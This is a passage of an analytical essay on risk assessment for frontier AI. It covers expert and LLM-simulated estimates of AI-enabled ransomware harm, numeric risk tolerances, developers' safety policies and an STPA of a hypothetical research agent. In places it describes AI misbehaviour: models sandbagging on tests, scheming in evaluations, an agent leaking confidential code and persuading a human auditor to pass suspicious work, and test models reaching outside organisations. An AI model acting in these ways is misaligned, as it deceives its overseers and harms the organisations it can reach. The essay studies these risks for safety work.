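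The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. This is partly because a 60% chance of getting into a network can rise by at most two-thirds, while the number of groups has no such limit. The experts also had real differences of opinion. Some expected AI to bring in newcomers. Others argued that the main barrier was gaining a ransomware gang's acceptance, and pointed out that one gang, LockBit, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

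Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should have if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. One expert's figure for the world with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts seem to have found the task hard, and readers of the averages should know that.

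### Language models in place of experts

The human estimates took weeks or months and covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. When they tested it on the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the inputs were multiplied together, the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

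The five simulated specialists agreed more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five answers came from the same system and probably shared its mistakes. One cybersecurity expert also checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated specialists partly explained this by saying that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the fall also came from how they gave their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. For quantities, the method calculates the average as:

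(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, so its average is 13.5. If the simulated specialist narrows the range to 5 to 15 but keeps 10 as the most likely value, the average falls to 10 and the estimated harm drops by 26%. The same change in four inputs would cut the estimated harm by 70%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons. But this problem also affects comparisons, because it can make risk appear to fall in one scenario while rising in another.

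### PRA for systems without a failure history

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of a particular crime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces their approach to practices in nuclear power and aviation. Because a new AI system has no failure record like the one nuclear analysts have for burst pipes, they begin with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then use event trees and fault trees to trace how these could lead to harm.

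They also simplify the calculation. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three others:

- the probability that the capability exists;
- the probability that someone misuses it, if it exists;
- the probability that the misuse causes harm.

The analyst places the result in a broad band, which can span a factor of ten or more, and combines it with a severity level from marginal to globally catastrophic.

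This lets an analyst assess a system before anything has gone wrong. The probabilities are degrees of belief in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and expressing them as bands discourages readers from treating them as measurements. But if each of the three factors is 0.1 and could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the product could be anywhere from about 0.00004 to 0.03, which is too wide a range even for a band that covers a factor of ten. The bands can also reverse a ranking, as Cox showed risk matrices can.

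Murray and colleagues think a systematic search like this may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They avoid this by modelling only a few, but they miss more scenarios as a result.

### Attackers who adapt and steps that share a cause

Unlike a relief valve, a criminal may respond to a fix by trying another attack. Suppose companies patch their software faster, and the chance of attackers getting into the network falls from 60% to 30%. The calculated harm then also falls by half. But the attackers might switch to stolen passwords or fraudulent emails, and most ransomware groups already get in by some route other than a software flaw. The actual reduction in harm could therefore be much smaller.

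Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, was known for stealing and encrypting data but increasingly just steals it. Murray and colleagues expect analysts to keep updating the models and to retire some of them. They left out new defences because they think attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible in the short term, but leaving out new defences would make a forecast for several years ahead too pessimistic.

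A higher chance of success could also attract more attackers. If AI doubles the chance of success and the extra profit doubles the number of groups, the harm quadruples. The experts estimated the number of groups separately and may have allowed for this effect, but the simulation does not link the number of groups to the chance of success.

The steps of an attack also share causes, such as the skill of the attackers and the quality of the company's defences. Suppose that half of all companies have good security, where each of six steps succeeds 10% of the time, and that the other half have poor security, where each succeeds 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time on average. Multiplying the six averages gives a 1.6% chance that the attack succeeds, but the true figure is about 27%, because nearly all successful attacks are on companies with poor security.

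The method reduces this error by asking experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. In this example, an attacker who has completed one step is probably inside a badly defended company, so the chance of completing the next step is 82%. Using 82% for each of the last five steps gives 19%, much closer to 27%. An expert who remembered that all the earlier steps had succeeded would get 27%. The method can therefore handle shared causes well only if experts make this adjustment while answering 50 questions.

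Murray and colleagues identify a shared cause of error that could make the estimates for every scenario too low at once. Testers may fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such an error to matter more than any other input once analysts include it, but their own calculations assume the test results are accurate.

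### Tests that stand in for ability

Even an accurate test may not measure the ability that matters. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive or persuade people. Yet the largest estimated increase from current AI was in the email fraud scenario, which depends mainly on persuasion. The simulated specialists justified the increase by saying that existing systems can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That reason is sensible, but it has little to do with the benchmark scores on which the estimate was supposed to be based. In the workshop, the human experts were unsure whether a system good at hacking puzzles would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

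The method also reduces each system's results to a single difficulty level, which can distort them. The best system the analysts knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the analysts treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

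A criminal who needs one working exploit may care more about the hardest task an AI system can solve, while one who needs consistent results may care more about the easy tasks it fails. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and suggest that future models use several tests for each input.

### Attacks that nobody listed

The analysts favoured scenarios based on attacks that had been common in the past. Murray and colleagues defend this for a 12-month forecast because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small share of the total in that time. This is reasonable for attacks that criminals need time to develop, but the method does not estimate how small that share is. In the cyber study, they say that modelling a threat nobody has thought of would need a different approach.

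A model can also miss routes within a scenario. In networks of causes, like those used for autonomous ships, analysts can add a "leak" term for the chance that something happens by a route not in the model, much as Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes gave attackers a 3% chance of success and unlisted routes independently gave 1%, the total would be about 4%, a third higher than the estimate without a leak term. Including even a rough value would make clear that the list is incomplete.

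The calculation also leaves out the AI developer's safeguards. It assumes that attackers have full use of the system, because determined people can still get around safeguards on leading models. An STPA team would probably start with those safeguards and ask how each one could fail. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets access. This would help a developer see the value of better safeguards, but the chance should differ between an amateur and a state's cyber unit.

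Leaving out safeguards and new defences makes the estimate too high, while leaving out new kinds of attack makes it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Numbers that others can check

Murray and colleagues reply to such criticism partly by welcoming it. They argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which vague words like "significant" do not. They also compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, whose safety practices took decades to develop. They cite Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* for this history, although the book argues against probabilistic risk assessment.

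Their baseline for ransomware supports this reply, because its reasoning is detailed enough for a reader to find a problem in it, which wouldn't be possible if the risk were only rated "high". LockBit's 190 affiliates had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. The analysts appear to cite this to support a figure of three or four successful attacks per person. But on their own assumptions about group sizes, an average affiliate has about four members, so LockBit's record suggests fewer than one successful attack per person. Court cases support a higher figure, since two convicted affiliates each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, but they may have been unusually active. A correction would lower the estimate of 350 attempts a year based on past attacks but not the estimate of 150 based on working time, so the final choice of 200 could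 still be about right.

The analysts also tested whether a reviewer would notice false numbers. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who misses 30% of such errors would still catch all three about a third of the time. The test also doesn't show that a reviewer would catch a mistake that experts all share.

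The best way to check a model would be to compare its predictions with what actually happens. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and actual damage does not change, people should doubt the model. They would also like to publish predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, and they think security companies could detect some of the larger predicted effects.

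This is a better test than is available for most PRAs, because cyberattacks are far more common than reactor accidents. But the predictions apply when attackers have full access to an AI system of a given ability and use it fully. If the damage didn't rise, a defender of the model could say that safeguards had worked, criminals had been slow to adopt AI, or companies had improved their security. Murray and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, which is that AI systems and criminal activity are changing at the same time. To make the test fair, they would need to state in advance how much access and adoption they expect by a given date.

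### When experts underestimate progress

The method relies on expert judgement about AI, so the past accuracy of such judgement matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Benchmark results can change quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic, its developer, ran.

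This does not mean that the probabilities in the ransomware model are too low. The experts were asked what would follow if AI solved a given task, not when it would do so. An expert could be years wrong about the date and still be right about how much such a system would help a criminal.

However, anyone using the model to plan ahead needs to estimate when AI will gain new abilities. Suppose the expected damage is $10 million a year with current AI and $100 million a year with AI that can solve every test task. If experts expect such AI in three years, they will predict $30 million of damage over that period. If it arrives after one year, the expected damage over the same three years is $210 million, seven times as much, even if every probability in the model was correct. People who set a limit on such risks should therefore also consider the estimates for abilities that experts expect to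 be several years away.

Experts who underestimate progress might also underestimate how much a more capable system could help an attacker. The institute's finding gives some reason to extend the upper end of their estimates, but not to multiply every figure by a fixed amount, because faster progress on tests need not produce equally fast growth in crime. The simulated specialists' estimates call for more caution, since they put the increase in harm even lower than the human experts' estimates did.

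Faster progress would also make the model outdated sooner. Its highest level is an AI system that can solve the hardest task the experts considered. Once a system reaches that level, the estimated harm stays the same even if later systems are more capable, until someone chooses harder tests and asks the experts again.

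## Numeric risk tolerances for frontier AI

An estimate of harm can settle a decision only if someone has also said how much harm is too much. A numeric risk tolerance is that limit expressed as a number. For example, a developer could declare that its model may add at most a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Developers have so far mostly published capability thresholds instead, and European rules let them describe the risk in words rather than numbers.

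### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its safety chapter, which commits each signatory to these steps:

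1. Write scenarios for each risk, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
2. Define tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. Explain how the tiers show whether a risk is acceptable. Leave a safety margin, in case the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability or people get round the safeguards.
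4. Develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable.

A signatory has to estimate probability but does not have to give a number. Samwald and colleagues accept qualitative estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. One reader could take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%. Cox's criticisms of risk matrices also apply to the matrix entry.

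The tiers require measurements of a model's ability, which can be precise but don't give the chance of an attack. A developer might set a tier at solving 60 of 100 hacking tasks and, to leave a margin, treat a model as having reached it once it solves 50.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. Fixing the criteria in advance at least keeps them from relaxing their standards just before a release. They can still revise their policy, but they must record how and why they changed it and show the new version to the EU's AI Office. A word like "severe" is harder to enforce, because a developer can interpret it more loosely without revising the policy.

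### The case for a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared capability thresholds with limits on risk itself, such as a cap on how far a model may raise the chance of a costly cyberattack. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since a model's abilities matter here for the harm they could lead to. But abilities are easier to test, so Koessler et al. recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those.

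Suppose a developer adopts the 1% limit above, and its analysts make these estimates:

| Hardest hacking task the model solves reliably | Chance of a $1 billion attack per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One that takes an expert an hour | 0.1% |
| One that takes a day | 0.4% |
| One that takes a week | 1.5% |
| One that takes a month | 6% |

The developer would need stronger safeguards before its model could solve week-long tasks. If the analysts think their figures could be three times too low, the risk at day-long tasks might be 1.2%, so the threshold should move down to a day. Even a rough estimate gives the developer a reason to choose one threshold over another. Without a limit on risk, it's hard to justify a threshold of a week rather than a month.

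Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. They add that a stated tolerance makes it visible when a developer later weakens its standards.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A numeric limit may still fail this test. If one team estimates the risk at 0.02% and another at 3%, they will disagree about whether the model exceeds a 1% limit, however precisely the developer has worded it. The teams at the ammonia store produced estimates that differed by a larger factor for several accidents. Evaluators are more likely to agree about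 a score on a named test, but not about a capability threshold such as "meaningful uplift".

### What developers have published

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each issued or revised between April and September 2025. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored these policies and seven others against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance.

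| Developer | Harm described in its policy | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | 13% |
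| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% |

None of the twelve policies combined a severity with a probability. A company could adopt OpenAI's definition whether it would accept a one in ten chance of thousands of deaths or only a one in a million chance.

Some capability thresholds include numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no developer scored above 10% on setting measurable standards for its misuse safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

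These scores are for published documents, so a developer's actual practice could be better or worse. The criteria come from an earlier paper by SaferAI researchers, who believe a tolerance should state both probability and severity. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the evaluation, also led the quantitative cyberattack study. The low scores show that developers have not published such numbers, but not that they were wrong to leave them out.

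Developers also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published policy. It is much easier to check whether a company has kept to a stated safeguard failure rate than whether it has reduced risk to an "acceptable" level.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues criticise clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies that let the companies judge their safeguards relative to what competitors do. If ten companies release similar models and each adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own contribution small, but together they add about 5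 points.

Verbal ratings can still lead to action without agreement on the probability of an attack. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber ability, the first of its models to reach that level, and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But the wording can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card of June 2026, a safety report published with its new models, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A reader can't tell from "significantly" how close the model came to that threshold.

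### Objections from system safety

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One of his seven lessons is to move from a probabilistic view of safety to a system-theoretic one. He argues that model design choices alone cannot make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on the people who use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it.

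A risk analyst could reply that a probability can account for the setting, as the ransomware estimates did by specifying the attackers and their targets. Dobbe's argument is therefore stronger against a tolerance set for a model without specifying its setting than against every use of probability.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West object instead that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They want AI in defence and other critical systems to meet the risk thresholds that already apply there. In 2023 Khlaaf had proposed that analysts define the conditions in which a general-purpose system will operate before they assess its risk.

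Khlaaf therefore supports thresholds but objects to weak ones chosen by the wrong people. She might worry about a limit like the illustrative 1% because it is 100 to 1,000 times the annual frequency of severe core damage that the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated for a reactor. Most core damage would also harm far fewer people than the catastrophes AI developers describe.

### An STPA of an AI research assistant

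*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a hypothetical AI agent that helps a company's staff with research and can read the company's confidential code. The loss to prevent was the theft of that code, and the hazard was the agent sending it outside the company. The control structure included the agent, the software that routes its work, two AI monitors, a human auditor who reviews suspicious output, and a team that can shut the agent down.

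He used STPA's set phrases to look for ways each command could become unsafe, then explored the causes of four unsafe control actions. Three of the resulting scenarios were:

- The team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
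- The software sends a command to clear the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug stops it from working and nothing checks the result.

The memory command has the same flaw as the Air Force relief valve, whose light showed only that power had reached the valve. The delayed shutdown resembles NASA's decision to keep flying while it investigated the foam. A test of the agent's abilities would probably not reveal either problem.

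Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He compared his results with a published safety argument that was meant only as a sketch, and he studied one hazard out of 18. His analysis gives good examples of what STPA can find, but it cannot show how much more STPA would find than another systematic method. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging evidence, although Google already knew about the incidents when it made that judgement.

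Mylius argues that qualitative expert judgement may be the best method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, since quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. But scarce data also make a rating of "low" unreliable, and the word doesn't show how unreliable it is. Mylius proposes STPA as a complement to capability thresholds, partly because its scenarios can show where a threshold is needed.

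Of these authors, Dobbe comes closest to rejecting numeric risk estimates. Mylius doubts their value for unprecedented events, but someone using his method could still add an estimate later. Khlaaf wants risk thresholds that suit a defined use and have public legitimacy. A developer could satisfy most of their objections by doing a better hazard analysis before setting a numeric risk tolerance.

### A flaw in the test arrangement

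In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let several of its models reach real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three of these organisations. No criminal had misused a model, and the problem came partly from how the tests were set up.

A tolerance for the chance that criminals misuse a released model would not have covered this. A broader tolerance for any harm the model causes would have covered it in principle, but analysts would still have needed to think of the test environment as a source of harm. That is easy to overlook because testing is how developers usually learn whether a model is dangerous.

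Setting a separate tolerance for each model creates another problem when several models share a flawed test arrangement. Suppose a company's test arrangement has a 2% chance a year of letting a model reach outside systems, and five models each account for a fifth of the tests. Each model's share of the risk is 0.4%, which is below a 1% limit, but the company's total is twice the limit. The company would need a tolerance that covers all its activities in a year, including tests.

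The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires developers to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before its release. But it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances, and dangerous tests can happen months before the model's market release.

The published STPA would have missed the flaw too. Mylius limited his analysis to the period after deployment and assumed that other teams had already tested the safeguards. But an analyst could easily have extended the method to the tests. One unsafe control action would be starting an evaluation while the model can reach outside systems. The tester's process model might be wrong because nothing confirms that the environment is closed. The obvious requirements are an independent check before each test and an automatic stop if the model contacts anything outside. Neither requirement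 depends on a probability, though this reconstruction benefits from hindsight.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers' safety arguments for concentrating on the moment of release. They observe that engineers do not consider an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. They want the argument to cover decisions from early development until the system is retired, which would give a reviewer a reason to ask about the tests as well as the results.

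Numbers would still help a company decide whether its checks are good enough. If auditors inspect 300 randomly chosen test set-ups and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. A company that runs 1,000 tests a year could still have up to ten faulty set-ups. A second barrier that independently fails one time in 100 would miss at most one of these faults every ten years, on average. If both barriers depend on the same configuration file, the second might add almost no protection.

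### A 1% limit and experts who disagree

Suppose a developer asks five experts for the annual chance that its model contributes to a $1 billion attack. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median estimate of 0.3% is within the 1% limit, but the average of 2.3% exceeds it.

If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the average. The other four experts average only 0.35%, so nearly all of the overall average comes from the fifth. The developer should find out why that expert is so worried. Perhaps the expert has misunderstood the safeguards, or has realised that managers could overrule the team responsible for a shutdown. An STPA would help the group discuss such reasons, and the others might then raise their estimates.

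The developer may also be able to act without resolving the disagreement. A safeguard that cut the risk tenfold would bring even the highest estimate down to 1%. One that only halved the risk would leave the average at 1.1%, slightly over the limit. The estimates would therefore help a developer choose between the two safeguards, even though they span a factor of 1,000.

A tolerance can do harm if the developer chooses how to combine the risk estimates after seeing them. The developer could pick the middle estimate, announce that the risk is below 1% and release the model. The tolerance should specify how to combine the estimates, and readers should be able to see the individual estimates.

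### How much remaining risk to accept

Supporters of numeric tolerances often reply to critics that a threshold without a number still implies one. This is partly right. Suppose a developer rejects a safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would reduce the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in damage. If the developer counts damage to others in full, rejecting the safeguard makes sense only if it would lower the annual chance of the attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. Others can then ask whether the developer believes the reduction would be that small.

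A verbal risk threshold doesn't always correspond to a definite number. A developer that releases a model because it poses no "severe" risk might do the same whether the probability of severe harm was 0.01% or 2%, without having considered the difference. The release shows only that the developer judged the risk acceptable. Nobody can infer a numeric tolerance from its policy, which is a reason for the developer to state one.

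Safety constraints leave a similar gap. One of Mylius's constraints is that the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company, which no monitor will enforce perfectly. If the monitors stopped 99% of attempts and the auditor stopped 90% of the rest, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If the agent can persuade the auditor, the figure could rise to one in 100. STPA helps analysts notice the persuasion, but the company can't tell from the constraint whether one in 1,000 would have been good enough.

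British safety regulation requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than starting from a fixed target. A risk meets this standard when the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI. They suggest that it eases the problem that even a negligible chance of human extinction could appear to carry infinite severity.

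The principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) doesn't seem to work when a catastrophe is treated as an infinite harm, because any finite cost is small by comparison. A developer following the principle literally could never stop adding safeguards or release a model unless it put a finite value on the catastrophe or named a probability small enough to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets numeric limits around the principle. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggested that an annual risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, would generally be unacceptable.

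Someone must also have the right to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues assign this to a "risk owner", who in practice would probably be the developer. That works better when an employer's own staff and customers bear most of the risk than when a company's model could harm people who have never used it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, which is close to Khlaaf's view.

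### Integrity levels and constraint-based safety

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the capability levels Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use could serve as an equivalent of safety integrity levels. An assessor determines the required safety integrity level from how much a risk must be reduced. Common industry standards could similarly specify which safeguards each AI capability level requires.

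Under current AI levels, a developer knows that a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but not how much of the risk those safeguards must remove. If the tolerance is 1% a year, safeguards must cut a 10% annual risk tenfold and a 50% annual risk fiftyfold. Once the required cut is known, a standard could require evidence that matches its size.

That evidence would be harder to interpret than a failure rate for a relief valve. Testers might use 300 failed attempts to show that fewer than 1% get past a safeguard, but an attacker can keep trying. If 100 different methods each had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried them all would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Besides setting a failure rate, the standard would need to limit how often someone can try or require the developer to detect repeated attempts.

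Developers could also mistake a test result for a risk estimate. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming in tests, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept what is left as residual risk. But that rate measures how often a model schemes in tests, not the chance of catastrophe. If the same rate applied to a million tasks a day, there could be up to 10,000 cases of scheming, and perhaps none would do serious damage. Estimating the risk would also require an estimate of how often a case leads to harm.

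*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Philip Koopman and William Widen, offers a way to combine constraints with numbers. It defines safety as meeting all of a system's safety constraints, which can include limits on risk and other requirements from the people affected. Under this definition, a robotaxi company could not justify running down pedestrians through careless driving by showing that its cars cause fewer deaths overall.

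For a frontier AI developer, such a list might include the following constraints, which are the author's illustration:

- The annual chance of a specified catastrophe, from all the company's models and tests together, stays below a limit set by a regulator.
- Nobody starts a hazardous test until an independent person has confirmed that the model cannot reach outside systems.
- The security team can shut a model down without permission from the managers who want its work finished.
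- No single failure of a safeguard can lead to the catastrophe.

The last item adapts an example safety goal from Ziosi and colleagues, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". It leads designers to add a second safeguard but, unlike the first item, doesn't specify how reliable the pair must be. The second item would have applied to the tests disclosed in July 2026 regardless of their estimated risk.

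Because the developer must meet every constraint, it cannot use a low risk estimate to excuse a missing check. If an inspector found that staff had started a test without the independent confirmation, the developer would have to stop testing until it had fixed the procedure, even if its analysts still put the annual risk at 0.2%.
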